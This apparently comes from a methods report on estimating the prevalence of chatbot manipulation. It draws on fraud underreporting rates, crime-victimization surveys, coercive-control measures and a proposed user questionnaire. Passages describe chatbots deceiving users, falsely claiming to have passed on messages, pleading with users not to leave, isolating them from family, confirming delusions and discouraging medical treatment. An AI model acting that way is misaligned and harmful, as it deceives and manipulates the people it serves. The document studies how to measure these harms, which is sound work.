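The whole gap of about $164 billion comes from the last row. Only 13% of people who reported a loss had lost $10,000 or more, but they accounted for 93% of the money. None of Raval's nine cases had an average loss that large, so there is no direct evidence for a reporting rate of either 6.7% or 100%. A rate of 20% would give a total of about $79 billion, and 50% would give $43 billion.

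Even within the range of Raval's data, the estimates depend heavily on which cases are used. If the reporting rate for all losses of $1,000 or more were AdvStrategy's instead of 6.7%, those losses would total $445 billion. At MoneyNow's rate, they would total $88 billion. The 2.0% rate for small losses depends almost entirely on PHLG, which was unusual because 90% of the complaints went to the money transfer companies Western Union and MoneyGram. Raval left PHLG out when comparing large and small losses. Without it, the average rate for small losses is 0.26%, and the first line of the calculation rises from $7.7 billion to $60 billion.

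These rates are also hard to apply to money, because Raval measured the share of people who complain rather than the share of lost money that appears in complaints. The FTC's method works only if, within each bracket, people who complained lost about as much on average as people who didn't. If people with larger losses within a bracket complain more often, the reports cover a larger share of the money lost than of the people who lost it, and the estimate is too high.

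Estimates of the number of victims depend on different assumptions from estimates of the money lost. In 2024, Sentinel had about 85,000 reports from older people who lost less than $10,000 and 25,000 from those who lost more. The reports of larger losses imply 25,000 victims if everyone reported, or 370,000 if 6.7% did. The reports of smaller losses imply 1.3 million victims if 6.7% reported, or 4.2 million if 2.0% did. An estimate of how many people chatbots harm would likewise depend mostly on how often people report minor harms, which researchers are least likely to learn from court cases and news stories.

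Older people reported about $3 billion in fraud losses for 2025, and the FTC estimates that their total losses, including unreported ones, were between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). The high figure is now nine times the low one, up from eight times the year before. One likely reason is that very large losses, whose reporting rate is the least certain, make up more of the total. Losses above $100,000 were 6% of older people's loss reports and 70% of the money (Almazora, 2026, *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*). The FTC says that the scale of underreporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood" (quoted in Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*).

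Some estimates apply one multiplier to all losses and give a single figure instead of a range. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies losses reported to the FBI by 7.1 to estimate total losses of $148.2 billion for 2025. The advocacy group's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), says this was 25.8% more than in 2024. With the same multiplier in both years, that increase is just the increase in reported losses. It can't show whether people lost more money or reported more of what they lost.

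### How a new website changed the rate

Reporting rates can change abruptly when an agency redesigns its complaint form. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) compares complaints from the 60 days before and after the FTC replaced its online form on October 22, 2020. The old form had seven steps, and people couldn't describe what had happened until the sixth. The new form had two steps and asked for the description in the first. The old site also told people early on that the FTC couldn't resolve individual complaints, which made many feel they were wasting their time. The new site stressed that reports help protect the community.

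Completed online complaints rose by 28%. The number of visitors did not change significantly, and neither did complaints by phone or to other organizations, so the increase came from visitors being more likely to finish their complaints. Fraud presumably did not rise by 28% that day, so analysts should have reduced the multiplier by about a fifth. An analyst who kept using the old one would have recorded a surge in victims.

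The redesign brought in some kinds of missing complaints more than others. The largest increases were in telemarketing and impostor scams, which reach many people but rarely cost them money. The redesign also failed to close the racial gap, as complaints rose by 31% among white consumers, 27% among Black consumers and 24% among Latino consumers. Descriptions were 36% shorter, although more people gave their age and the name of the company. A shorter form for chatbot complaints might similarly bring in more reports with less of the detail analysts need to recognize manipulation.

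The reporting rate could change much more for a chatbot. If a developer added a "report manipulation" button beside every reply, users wouldn't have to find a regulator's website. Complaints could multiply in a week even if the chatbot's behavior stayed the same, and comparing them with complaints about a rival that had no button would mean very little.

### Applying fraud rates to chatbots

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 valid complaints from people whom a chatbot manipulated. Those complaints would represent about 7,000 victims at MoneyNow's reporting rate and 2.9 million at Case B's. The second estimate is more than 400 times the first, and the complaints alone don't show which is closer to the truth.

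Most chatbot manipulation probably resembles Case B more than MoneyNow, and its reporting rate may be lower still. Case B's victims had lost money, so they could find the charge on a statement and try to get the money back. Someone whom a chatbot has talked out of a friendship or pushed toward a political opinion has no charge to find or refund to request, and there may be no single moment when they discover what happened. Case B's rate therefore isn't a safe lower limit for every kind of harm. Severe cases are different, because a hospital stay or a death gives relatives a clear event to report and a strong reason to complain. News coverage could also push the rate up.

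A large multiplier also magnifies mistakes in sorting complaints. At Case B's rate, each complaint that an analyst wrongly labels as manipulation adds about 2,900 victims to the estimate. Chance also matters when there are few complaints. If an analyst finds 10 valid ones in a year, the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18, so the estimate would range from about 14,000 to 53,000 victims even if the reporting rate were known exactly.

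Each type of harm needs its own reporting rate. Suppose 5% of people who lose savings by following a chatbot's advice complain, but only 0.05% of those who become harmfully dependent on one do. A regulator receives 90 complaints about savings and 10 about dependence, which represent 1,800 and 20,000 people. That is 21,800 people for 100 complaints, or an overall multiplier of 218. The next year, complaints about savings double to 180 and those about dependence stay at 10. The number of people harmed has risen by 8%, to 23,600, but multiplying all 190 complaints by 218 would give about 41,400, a rise of 90%.

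The rates also need updating, because publicity or a new complaint form can change the share of harmed people who report. A rate measured for one company may not apply to another, even if their chatbots are equally manipulative. Users of a companion app, for example, may have different reasons to keep quiet than users of a work assistant.

Medicine has dealt with underreporting for longer. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported, which implies a multiplier of about 17. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, which implies multipliers from about 6 to 50. Drug regulators mostly use reports of side effects to spot new dangers, and the US Food and Drug Administration warns against using them to calculate how common a side effect is. Drug regulators also have advantages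 that a chatbot regulator lacks. Prescription records show roughly how many people took a drug, and a doctor can often judge whether it caused the symptom. Complaints about chatbots can also serve as warnings, since a handful of detailed accounts may reveal a dangerous pattern long before anyone can estimate how common it is.

### Conversation logs as a customer list

A chatbot developer could measure the reporting rate among its own users instead of using one from fraud research. Raval points out that the weighting method would suit any setting with data on both a product's users and the people who complain, and gives online retailers as an example. A developer could use its conversation logs in place of the customer databases from the FTC's cases.

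The developer would first choose one pattern, such as companion replies that pressure a user not to leave, and one time period. It would use a classifier to find the accounts in which the pattern occurred, and people would check a sample of the results. It would then search its support messages and in-app reports for complaints from those accounts. It could include complaints to a regulator if it and the regulator could lawfully match names or email addresses. The reporting rate is the share of accounts with the pattern that had a relevant complaint. The denominator includes users who noticed nothing, as it did in Raval's study.

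To find 100 complainants, the developer would need about 290,000 accounts with the pattern at Case B's reporting rate, or 700 at MoneyNow's. False alarms from the classifier are a more serious problem than the number of accounts needed. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 accounts, only 500 of them correctly, and two of those 500 users complained. The reporting rate would appear to be 0.2% instead of 0.4%, and an analyst who used the lower rate would estimate twice as many victims as there are.

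Complaints from accounts that the classifier did not flag are also worth reading, because some will describe manipulation that it missed. But they can't show what share of all cases it misses, since people who complain probably had more obvious or more severe experiences than people who don't. Some users will also have deleted the conversation they are complaining about, and the developer would have to count those complaints separately.

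In fraud cases, a company's customer list shows whom it charged, but a chatbot's logs mostly show which users were exposed to a manipulative reply. A reporting rate calculated from those logs is therefore complaints per exposed user, and dividing the number of complaints by it gives the number of people exposed. To estimate how many were harmed, the developer would have to ask a sample of those users what happened afterward.

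If a developer has a reliable count of affected accounts, it doesn't need complaints to estimate exposure on its own service. The measured reporting rate is more useful to others. A regulator could apply it to complaints about a similar product whose logs it can't see, after adjusting for differences in users and in how easy it is to complain. With rates from several developers, the regulator could also see how much reporting varies, which would give a better idea of the uncertainty than nine old fraud cases can.

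## Surveying users about what happened to them

A survey can reach people who never complained, because researchers choose whom to contact and ask everyone the same questions. Governments have estimated unreported crime this way for half a century, and surveys of chatbot users could use the same tested design. The crime surveys also show how much results depend on the questions, since two surveys of the same population in the same year have produced estimates that differed tenfold.

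### How a victimization survey works

Researchers first draw a random sample of the population, so that people with a grievance are no more likely than others to be in it. The US National Crime Victimization Survey covers about 240,000 people in 150,000 households a year, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Examining Financial Fraud Against Older Adults*. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), interviews about 34,500, according to *Developing and Testing New Domestic Abuse Questions and Approach*. It excludes children under 16 and anyone living in a student hall, care home or prison, as ONS explains in *Crime in England and Wales: year ending June 2026*. Those gaps may matter little for measuring burglary, but they may matter more for chatbot harm because teenagers and students are probably among the heaviest users.

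Interviewers first ask screening questions to find out whether anything relevant happened. A yes leads to an incident form with detailed questions about where the event took place, who did it and what followed. Analysts classify the event from those answers, so someone who says yes to a question about threats but then describes a rude driver may not be counted as a crime victim.

The questions cover a fixed reference period, six months in the US survey and 12 in the English and Welsh one. People often remember a striking event as more recent than it was, so they report things that happened before the period began. This error, called telescoping, raises the estimate. The US survey limits it by interviewing the same households repeatedly. According to RTI International, a research institute that works on the survey, each interview marks the start of the period covered by the next. The interviewer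 can then leave out a burglary that the household reported last time. A one-off survey has no earlier interview to check against, but it can use a memorable starting date, such as New Year's Day. Many chatbot users can also check their chat history for the date of a conversation, a record most crime victims lack.

Surveys need a separate rule for repeated events, because a person whose partner hits them every week can't fill in a form for each assault. The US survey treats six or more similar incidents that the victim can't tell apart as a series. It records the details of the latest one and accepts the victim's estimate of the number, up to ten. For many years, the English and Welsh survey counted at most five. These caps keep a few victims' answers from causing large yearly swings in the national total, but they also undercount incidents among the people who suffer most. Measuring prevalence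 avoids this problem because each victim counts once. If a companion app pleads with users to stay every time they say goodbye, they could report whether this happened much more reliably than how often.

### What the fraud surveys found

At the end of 2017, interviewers for the US survey asked adults about fraud for the first time. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) reports that 1.25% of adults, or about 3.0 million people, had lost money to personal financial fraud in the previous 12 months. Of these victims, 77% had told family or friends, 14% the police and 10% a federal consumer agency. There appear to be no later figures from this source.

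Newer figures come from England and Wales, where ONS estimates that there were 4.5 million incidents of fraud in the survey for the year to June 2026, up 11% on the year before. That is roughly nine incidents for every 100 people aged 16 or over, but the share of people defrauded must be lower because some were victims more than once. The public made 348,944 reports directly to Report Fraud, the national reporting service, or about one for every 13 incidents. This ratio is only a rough guide to how often victims report, because the survey's incidents cover a longer period than the reports do and the financial industry separately passed on well over a million more cases.

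The fraud figure for England and Wales is seven times the US figure partly because the two surveys define fraud differently. Of the 4.5 million incidents in England and Wales, 2.8 million involved bank and credit accounts, and the US survey counts much of that as identity theft, which it measures separately. *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey Supplemental Fraud Survey* (Langton, Krebs and colleagues, 2023) removed identity theft from the 2017 figure for England and Wales, which reduced it from 6.4% to 1.5%. The lower figure is approximate. It comes from dividing 909,000 victims by 59 million people, which is about the whole population, including children. The ONS report *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales: year ending March 2025* gives almost the same number, 910,000, as a count of incidents. Including children lowers the rate and counting incidents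 as victims raises it, so 1.5% may not be far off.

A count of incidents is also a poor measure of harm. In the survey for the year to March 2025, about 3 million of 4.2 million frauds involved a loss, and the victim got all the money back in 2.1 million of those. That leaves about 0.9 million, or roughly one in five of all frauds, in which victims didn't recover all their money. In 40% of incidents, victims said the fraud hadn't affected them at all.

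From earlier studies, the people who ran the US crime survey had expected about 12% of adults to be victims, ten times what they found. Langton and colleagues compared the result with 14 other sources, including nine surveys with rates from 1.5% to 21%. The rates differ partly because some surveys use a broader definition of fraud. An FTC survey counted people who had paid for a business opportunity and earned less than half of what they had been led to expect. The crime survey asked people whether someone had tricked or lied to them, and whether they had failed to get all their money back. Someone who bought an honest franchise and ran it badly could count as a victim in the FTC survey but not in the crime survey.

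The crime survey's designers had good reason to be strict. In about 340 test interviews, many people said yes to early versions of the questions because an investment had simply lost money or their fast food didn't look like the picture. The designers reworded the questions until such answers became rare, but the survey may also have missed real victims. The FTC asked about roughly 18 specific schemes, such as paying someone to remove true but negative information from a credit record. The crime survey asked one broad question about products and services that never arrived or turned out to be a scam, and asked for details only after a yes. People who paid for credit repair may not think of it when they hear that question.

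There are signs that the survey missed people. It implies that about 93,000 victims complained to the FTC in 2017, while the FTC's Consumer Sentinel database held 1.1 million reports of comparable frauds. Both figures can be right, because many of those reports came through other organizations or from people who had lost nothing, but the gap is very wide.

In Langton and colleagues' list, the smaller surveys found higher rates of fraud. The three surveys with more than 10,000 respondents found rates between 1.25% and 2.1%, the five with 2,000 to 5,000 found between 6.6% and 16.5%, and the two with about 1,000 found 18% and 21%. A small sample makes an estimate less precise, but it shouldn't make it higher. However, small surveys are often about fraud alone, and people who have experienced fraud may be more willing to take part. A poll that invites people to describe their bad experiences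 with AI could overestimate harm for the same reason.

The estimate depends more on who counts as a victim than on sampling error. The 1.25% figure had a margin of error of about 0.12 percentage points either way, but Morgan's estimates from the same interviews range from 0.78% to 1.60%, depending on conditions such as whether victims must also have tried to recover their money.

### Naming the crime or describing the act

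*The Sexual Victimization of College Women* (Fisher, Cullen and Turner, 2000) provides the clearest test of question wording. In early 1997, one survey firm telephoned two national samples of women at US colleges and asked what had happened to them since the school year began. The first group heard behaviorally specific questions, each describing a particular sexual act and the use of force or threats in graphic terms, without the word "rape". The second group heard the national crime survey's questions, which ask whether anyone has attacked or threatened the respondent, list "rape" among several short cues, and mention forced or unwanted sexual acts. In both groups, researchers used an incident form to classify each event.

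| | Questions describing acts (4,446 women) | Crime-survey questions (4,432 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed rape | 1.66% (74 women) | 0.16% (7 women) |
| Attempted rape | 1.10% (49 women) | 0.18% (8 women) |
| Threat of rape | 0.31% (14 women) | 0.07% (3 women) |

Chance can't explain the difference in the first row, because the margins of error don't overlap (1.29% to 2.04% for one group and 0.04% to 0.27% for the other). But the screening questions may not account for all of it. *Measuring Rape Against Women* (Fisher, 2004) reports that the first group had received a letter about "unwanted sexual experiences" and the second a letter about criminal victimization. The first group's interviews also averaged 26 minutes, compared with 13 for the second, and the incident forms differed, so the tenfold gap measures the effect of the whole approach.

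Women in the first group also said whether they considered each incident a rape. They said yes for 40 (46.5%) of the 86 incidents that the researchers had classified as completed rapes. If the crime-survey questions had missed only the incidents that women didn't call rape, the rate from those questions would have been about 0.8%. It was 0.16%, so it seems that many women who would have called the event rape still didn't mention it when the interview was about crime in general.

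Critics of behaviorally specific questions take the 46.5% as evidence that such surveys overcount, since they label women as victims of something the women don't recognize. Fisher and colleagues reply that a woman may not know the legal definition, or may not want to think of someone she knows as a rapist, and they admit that little research exists to settle the matter. The same dispute would arise over chatbots. Whether someone is worse off depends partly on their own opinion, but whether a chatbot deceived them does not, so a questionnaire has to ask about the event and its consequences separately.

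It is also unclear whether describing the act would raise estimates as much for other kinds of harm, because sexual violence is unusually hard to mention to a stranger. But specific questions may make even more difference for manipulation, because people use the word so differently. One person may call an irritating advertisement manipulative, while another wouldn't use the word for a chatbot that had talked them out of seeing their family.

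### Measuring control within a relationship

The closest human parallel to manipulation by a companion app is coercive control, in which one person dominates another through a pattern of acts such as isolating, monitoring or humiliating them. It builds up over months, and a single act may look harmless or even affectionate. Coercive control became a criminal offense in England and Wales in 2015, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) has been trying to measure it since then.

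*Developing a measure of controlling or coercive behaviour*, by ONS (2019), describes the first attempt at such a measure. From April 2017, a random half of respondents answered new questions in place of an older one about non-physical abuse. The new questions listed nine behaviors and asked whether a partner had done any of them "repeatedly or continuously" in the last 12 months. People who said yes were asked how much they had suffered from six effects, such as fear of violence or feeling unable to leave. Respondents counted as victims if they reported at least one behavior and had suffered seriously enough from at least one of four specific effects among the six.

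By this measure, 1.7% of people had been victims of a partner in the past year, compared with 3.0% by the old question. At least one of the behaviors was reported by 4.7% of women and 4.2% of men, but only 2.2% and 1.2% counted as victims once ONS took the effects into account. ONS couldn't tell whether men suffered less or whether the list of effects, which was mostly about fear, described women's experiences better. A chatbot survey that used the same list would count almost no victims, since few users are afraid that an app will hurt them. It would need to list losses that chatbots can cause, such as the loss of money, friendships, sleep or medical treatment.

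In another, more worrying check, only a third of the people who said in the new questions that a partner had repeatedly forced them into sexual acts also reported a sexual assault by a partner elsewhere in the survey. ONS withdrew the questions in April 2019.

Among people these questions identified as victims of coercive control but no other partner abuse, 29.6% said they would call it domestic abuse. In the US fraud survey, about 77% of victims agreed that they had been defrauded. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, but it makes sense that a missing sum of money is easier to name than a pattern in a relationship. The share of manipulated companion app users who would call it manipulation is probably closer to 29.6% than to 77%.

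The replacement questions took years to develop and entered the survey permanently in April 2025. In an evaluation of the trial, ONS (2025) reports that 8.0% of people had experienced domestic abuse in the last year if one behavior was enough to count, and 5.0% if two were required. ONS set the threshold at one. Nearly a fifth of people who had experienced only a single behavior since the age of 16 had suffered physical or sexual abuse, and a higher threshold would have left them out.

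Because space is limited, the survey asks about effects only over the whole of adult life, so the annual figure doesn't reflect them. Women's Aid, a charity for abused women, objected that publishing the behaviors without their impact misrepresents abuse and understates how much more of it falls on women. *Developing and Testing New Domestic Abuse Questions and Approach* explains that the researchers who helped develop the questions had recommended using both behaviors and impact to sort victims into "high" and "low" abuse profiles. ONS accepts that a short questionnaire can't establish whether the offense of coercive control took place.

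Victims who helped test the questions said they couldn't count individual acts of abuse. They preferred a yes-or-no question with a word like "repeatedly" for controlling behavior, and could answer in broad ranges such as "two to five times" for physical violence.

Even the settled questions haven't produced steady figures over time. The share of people who had experienced domestic abuse in the last year rose from 7.8% to 9.6% in the survey for the year to March 2026. ONS thinks part of the rise is real, but that changes to the questionnaire and how it was introduced probably affected the size of the increase.

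### A questionnaire for chatbot users

The questions below apply these lessons to chatbots. They are written for a survey in early July, so a reference period starting on New Year's Day covers about six months. The survey's introduction should use the phrase "experiences with chatbots" and avoid words like "harm", "victim" and "manipulated".

Since New Year's Day, has a chatbot or companion app:

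1. tried to keep you talking after you said you wanted to stop, for example by saying it would be lonely without you?
2. told you it had done something for you, such as passing on a message, when you later found out that it hadn't?
3. told you something about a product, an investment or a payment that you acted on and later found out was untrue?
4. encouraged you to see less of a friend, partner or relative, or to keep something secret from them?
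5. told you that people were watching you or plotting against you, or that you had a special power or mission?
6. encouraged you to stop or change a medical treatment, or to stay away from a doctor or therapist?

For each yes, the respondent then answers:

- What did the chatbot say, and what did you do? Please describe the most recent time in your own words.
- Did this happen once, two to five times, or more often?
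- Did any of these follow: losing money; falling out with someone; missing sleep, work or school; a health problem; serious distress; doing something you regret; none of these?
- If the chatbot hadn't said this, would the same thing have happened anyway: definitely, probably, probably not, or definitely not?
- Before today, whom had you told: a friend or relative, the company, a bank, a doctor, the police, a regulator, or nobody?

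Questions 1, 4, 5 and 6 don't require the user to think the chatbot did anything wrong. This matters most for question 5. Someone who still believes the neighbors are spying on them would say no if asked whether a chatbot had confirmed a false belief, but may well say yes to a question about what it told them. Questions 2 and 3, however, require the user to have found out the truth.

Respondents are asked to describe what happened in their own words because any of these events can be innocent. A chatbot that encourages someone to see less of a violent partner is giving good advice, and one that questions a prescription may have spotted a real error. Two trained readers could judge each description independently. They would count a respondent as exposed if the chatbot deceived them or exploited their judgment, and as harmed if a loss followed that probably wouldn't have happened otherwise.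 The respondent's own view of the cause is weak evidence, since nobody can observe what they would have done without the chatbot, but it lets the readers exclude cases in which the chatbot merely agreed with a decision the respondent had already made.

Respondents report the consequences of each event separately, because in its first trial ONS asked about all the behaviors together and couldn't tell which had caused which effect. A final question could ask whether they would say that the chatbot had manipulated them. Asking this last keeps it from affecting the other answers, and the responses would show how many victims a survey would miss if it used the word "manipulated."

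### How many people to ask

For a simple random sample, the number of people needed is

**n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²**

where p is the expected prevalence and m is the margin of error at the usual 95% level. For a prevalence of 0.5% and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.005 × 0.995 / 0.001², or about 19,000 people. Among them would be about 95 victims.

Real surveys need more respondents than the formula for a simple random sample implies, because they sample people in clusters and give some answers more weight than others. The US fraud survey had 66,229 respondents, and its margin of error was about 1.4 times what the formula implies. If a chatbot survey's margin of error were larger by the same factor, it would need about 36,000 respondents. All of them would have to be chatbot users, so if half of adults used chatbots, interviewers would have to approach twice as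 many people.

Measuring a change in prevalence is even harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.5% to 0.4%, researchers would need to survey about 70,000 people in each of the two years, even with simple random samples. Breaking the total down by type of harm soon leaves few respondents in each category, even in a large sample. For example, the US survey's estimate of 36,010 victims of investment fraud is based on ten or fewer respondents.

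### Mistaken yeses

A larger sample doesn't help with people who say yes by mistake. Some misunderstand the question or misremember the date, and others click through an online form without reading it. Like a classifier's false alarms, they can outnumber the true cases when the event is rare. Take 100,000 users, of whom 0.5% are victims. Suppose that half of the victims answer yes, the rest having forgotten, failed to notice or decided to conceal it, and that 1% of everyone else says yes in error:

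| | Answer yes | Answer no |
|---|---|---|
| 500 victims | 250 | 250 |
| 99,500 others | 995 | 98,505 |

About 80% of the yes answers are false, and the survey gives a prevalence of 1.2% when the true figure is 0.5%. Half of victims stay silent, but they are too few to offset the false yes answers.

The correction formula for imperfect tests would recover the 0.5% only if researchers knew both error rates. If they put the rate of mistaken yeses at 1.25% instead of 1%, the estimate would fall to zero.

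The incident form is worth including because its descriptions help researchers screen out false yeses. Suppose that readers of the descriptions reject 90% of the false yeses and wrongly reject 10% of the true ones. About 225 real cases and 100 false ones remain, so nearly 70% of the accepted cases are real. The estimated prevalence would then be 0.32%, which is too low but easier to interpret, because most of the remaining error comes from victims who said no. Researchers can also check the accuracy of this screening by having a second team reread a sample of descriptions, or by asking respondents to look up the conversation and confirm what the chatbot wrote.

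Researchers can estimate how many people answer carelessly by asking about an event that can't have happened, such as a conversation with an app that doesn't exist. If someone says yes, their other answers are unreliable too. This won't catch people who sincerely misunderstand a question, so the questions also need testing on ordinary users before the survey starts. Without such testing, the fraud survey would have counted disappointing hamburgers as fraud.

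### Influence that nobody noticed

A survey question that describes an event helps people who noticed what a chatbot did but never thought of it as manipulation, but it doesn't help people who never noticed the event. If a shopping assistant left out a cheaper product, or a chatbot brought up one side of a political question week after week, a user who didn't notice can't report it, however well the question is worded. Many of these users would say yes if asked whether they bought something a chatbot recommended, but so would many people who had received honest advice.

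In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of people noticed the steering, so assuming that half of victims answer yes is optimistic when the influence is hidden. If 20% of the victims in the example said yes, there would be 100 true yeses and 995 false ones, so 91% of the yeses would be false.

A survey can't show how many people were manipulated without noticing, because they answer exactly like users to whom nothing happened. Experiments can help estimate this number for particular kinds of influence, since the experimenters know whom they steered. They can also measure how often people suspect manipulation that didn't happen. In the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants on average rated the ordinary chatbot almost as biased as the covertly persuasive one. A survey that treated any suspicion of bias as a sign of manipulation would have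 counted many people whose chatbot had no hidden instruction.

### Surveys of AI users and of Instagram users

Polls about chatbots in 2026 have mostly asked about use and attitudes. YouGov's June poll did ask whether people had confided a secret in a chatbot, but not whether any harm followed, and its sample of 1,126 would be far too small to measure a rare harm. If 0.5% of people had been harmed, the sample would include five or six victims, and the estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. If 1% of non-victims mistakenly answered yes, they would add about 11 false reports. *The Rise of AI Companions* quotes users describing their experiences, which can help researchers write realistic questions but can't show how common an experience is.

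Surveys of AI harm could easily produce alarming figures by asking a looser question, as some fraud surveys do. Rueda (2026), in *One-Third of Financial Fraud Victims Did Not Contact Law Enforcement*, reports that 62% of people in a survey for a US financial planners' organization had confronted financial fraud in the past three years or knew someone who had. One victim with many friends can be counted many times in that figure. The survey also implies that about two thirds of victims contacted law enforcement, compared with the 14% who told the police in the government's survey.

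The nearest thing to a large survey of harm among a technology's users came from Meta, which owns Instagram. From June 27 to July 8, 2021, Meta asked almost 240,000 Instagram users about 22 kinds of bad experience, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. That is more than 12 times the sample in the example above. Meta explained in an internal document that this survey drew on problems users had raised, while another of its surveys covered only experiences that broke the company's rules. A chatbot developer would need to make the same choice, since a companion chatbot that pleads with users to stay may not be breaking any rule.

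*His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023) reports that 13% of users under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. Nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images, according to a court filing described by Claims Journal (2026).

By the standards of the crime surveys, this one had clear strengths. Meta sampled its users at random and asked about only seven days, which leaves less room for forgetting, though respondents can still include an event from the week before. Its weakness was its wording. Meta's spokesman said that the survey hadn't defined unwanted advances precisely, and the company had already revised its first figures downward after a reassessment. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called such surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition. The fraud surveys partly support his complaint, but researchers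 usually respond to such problems by adding an incident form and testing the questions, and a company with access to hundreds of thousands of respondents can do both.

Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 doesn't give the number of teenagers affected in a year, because the same teenagers may be affected every week. A survey inside an app reaches only people who still use it. Someone who deleted a companion app after it damaged their marriage won't see the invitation, but a household survey could still reach them.

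## Getting truthful answers about embarrassing experiences

Some people who know what a chatbot did to them will still deny it in a survey. Researchers can measure how often this happens only if they have another record of the incident. In a known-victim check, also called a reverse record check, they select people from police files or a similar list, ask them the same questions as everyone else, and count how many report the recorded incident.

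### Interviewing known victims

US officials ran several of these checks while designing the national crime survey. In January 1971, Census Bureau interviewers tried to interview 620 people in and around San Jose, California, whom police files listed as victims of crimes in 1970. The interviewers didn't know where the names had come from. They interviewed 394 of these people, and about three quarters of those interviewed mentioned the crime.

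| Crime in the police file | Victims interviewed | Share who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 104 | 90% |
| Larceny | 84 | 81% |
| Robbery | 80 | 76% |
| Rape | 45 | 67% |
| Assault | 81 | 48% |

Victims of violent crime mentioned 75% of attacks by strangers, 58% of attacks by people they knew and 22% of attacks by relatives, though only 18 cases involved relatives. Forgetting probably explains little of this pattern, since the researchers found that asking about the past 12 months was no worse than asking about the past six for establishing whether a crime had happened. A man whose brother hit him may want to protect the brother, or may not think a crime survey covers that. People attached to a companion app could have similar reasons for keeping quiet.

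In 2010 a research firm telephoned 723 known fraud victims for AARP, an American organization for older people. *The Scope of the Problem* (Deevy and Beals, 2013) reports that 44.4% of the victims under 55 and 63.1% of the older ones denied ever having lost money to fraud, as did 70% of lottery scam victims. The names came from law enforcement lists, which included customers of fraudulent companies as well as people who had complained. Some of those customers may never have realized that the company had cheated them, so some of the denials may have been sincere.

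DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, found less denial than AARP's telephone survey. They wrote to 4,081 addresses from which someone had mailed money to scammers, using a list from US postal inspectors who had intercepted the envelopes. Of the 823 respondents aged 60 or over, 36% reported no fraud in the previous 12 months. Respondents answered on paper or online, without an interviewer, and were asked whether they had paid money in response to particular kinds of offer. These methods may have reduced denial, but the comparison is loose because the two surveys covered different frauds and only 23% of the households replied. Some of the 36% may also have answered truthfully, since the researchers had no names and may have reached a different member of the household, and some of the payments may have been more than a year old.

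For *8 in 10 Fraud Victims May Not Know They've Experienced a Scam*, AARP recontacted 890 people who had said in a survey a year earlier that they spent money in at least one of 26 situations. All 26 were common scams, but the questions didn't call them scams. When contacted again, 81% did not report having lost money to one. AARP suggests that they were unaware, had forgotten or felt embarrassed. Some may never have been victims, since the only evidence was their own earlier answer. Someone who had given to a real charity could easily have said yes to a description of a fake one.

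None of these studies separates people who hide an event from people who don't know about it, and the two groups need different remedies. Suppose 60 out of 100 manipulated users say no. If 45 never noticed, 5 forgot and 10 are hiding it, a perfectly private survey would raise the number of yeses from 40 to 50. If only 5 never noticed, 5 forgot and 50 are hiding it, the same survey would raise it to 90. A known-victim check gives a denial rate of 60% in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers could show respondents the record after the interview and ask why they hadn't mentioned it, much as Salvi and colleagues revealed the sponsored titles to their book buyers. Some people would still not admit to hiding anything. Others would learn of a loss they hadn't known about, so interviewers would need to be ready to offer help.

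The people on such lists also differ from other victims, as Schneider (1981) warned, and those who agree to an interview may differ again. Most of the San Jose victims had presumably already described the crime to a police officer, so people who had told nobody would probably be less forthcoming. A list drawn from a chatbot's conversation logs would avoid part of this problem because it wouldn't depend on anyone having complained. But a check on known victims can measure only missed cases, not how many other people say yes by mistake.

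### Comparing answers with donated chats

Chat histories provide a different check on what people say. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people talk with invented characters. Of these participants, 237 also donated chat histories for an extra $20, providing 4,664 conversations. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

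Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots. When the researchers asked them to describe the relationship in a few keywords, 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship.

These figures do not show that eight in ten users were hiding something. The survey asked for one primary use, so someone who mostly played adventure games but sometimes confided in a character could truthfully answer "entertainment". A single conversation was enough to put a donor in the 92.9%, and a romance within a made-up story could count. The keyword question may also have raised the middle figure. Its full wording, given in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, offered "friend" and "partner" among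 four example answers.

The 92.9% figure is also hard to reconcile with another result. The researchers report that 47.8% of people who had not chosen companionship as their main use had at least one such conversation. If donors resembled the whole sample in their stated use, at most about 54% of all donors would have had one. Either figure would still show that companionship was much more common than the answers to the first question suggest.

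The donors tended to be more willing to disclose personal matters and to have lower well-being than people who didn't share their chats. They could also choose which conversations to share and could remove sensitive passages. Users with the most embarrassing histories may have shared nothing.

A later study of Character.AI users, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), asked people to rate separately how much they used it for each purpose. If a user answers that question by reporting no companionship but has months of intimate chats, the chats contradict the answer. A survey of manipulation also needs its questions to match what researchers look for in the chats. If it asks whether, since New Year's Day, a companion app has pleaded with the user to stay, researchers should look for pleading in that user's chats from that period, not for anything a classifier might call manipulative.

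### Leaving out the interviewer

The simplest remedy is to let people fill in the form themselves. Deevy and Beals cite an experiment in which white respondents expressed more racial prejudice on a questionnaire than to an interviewer. They also cite a review of many studies in which people admitted more illegal drug use when they didn't have to say it aloud. Chatbot users are used to typing private things, so the method should suit them.

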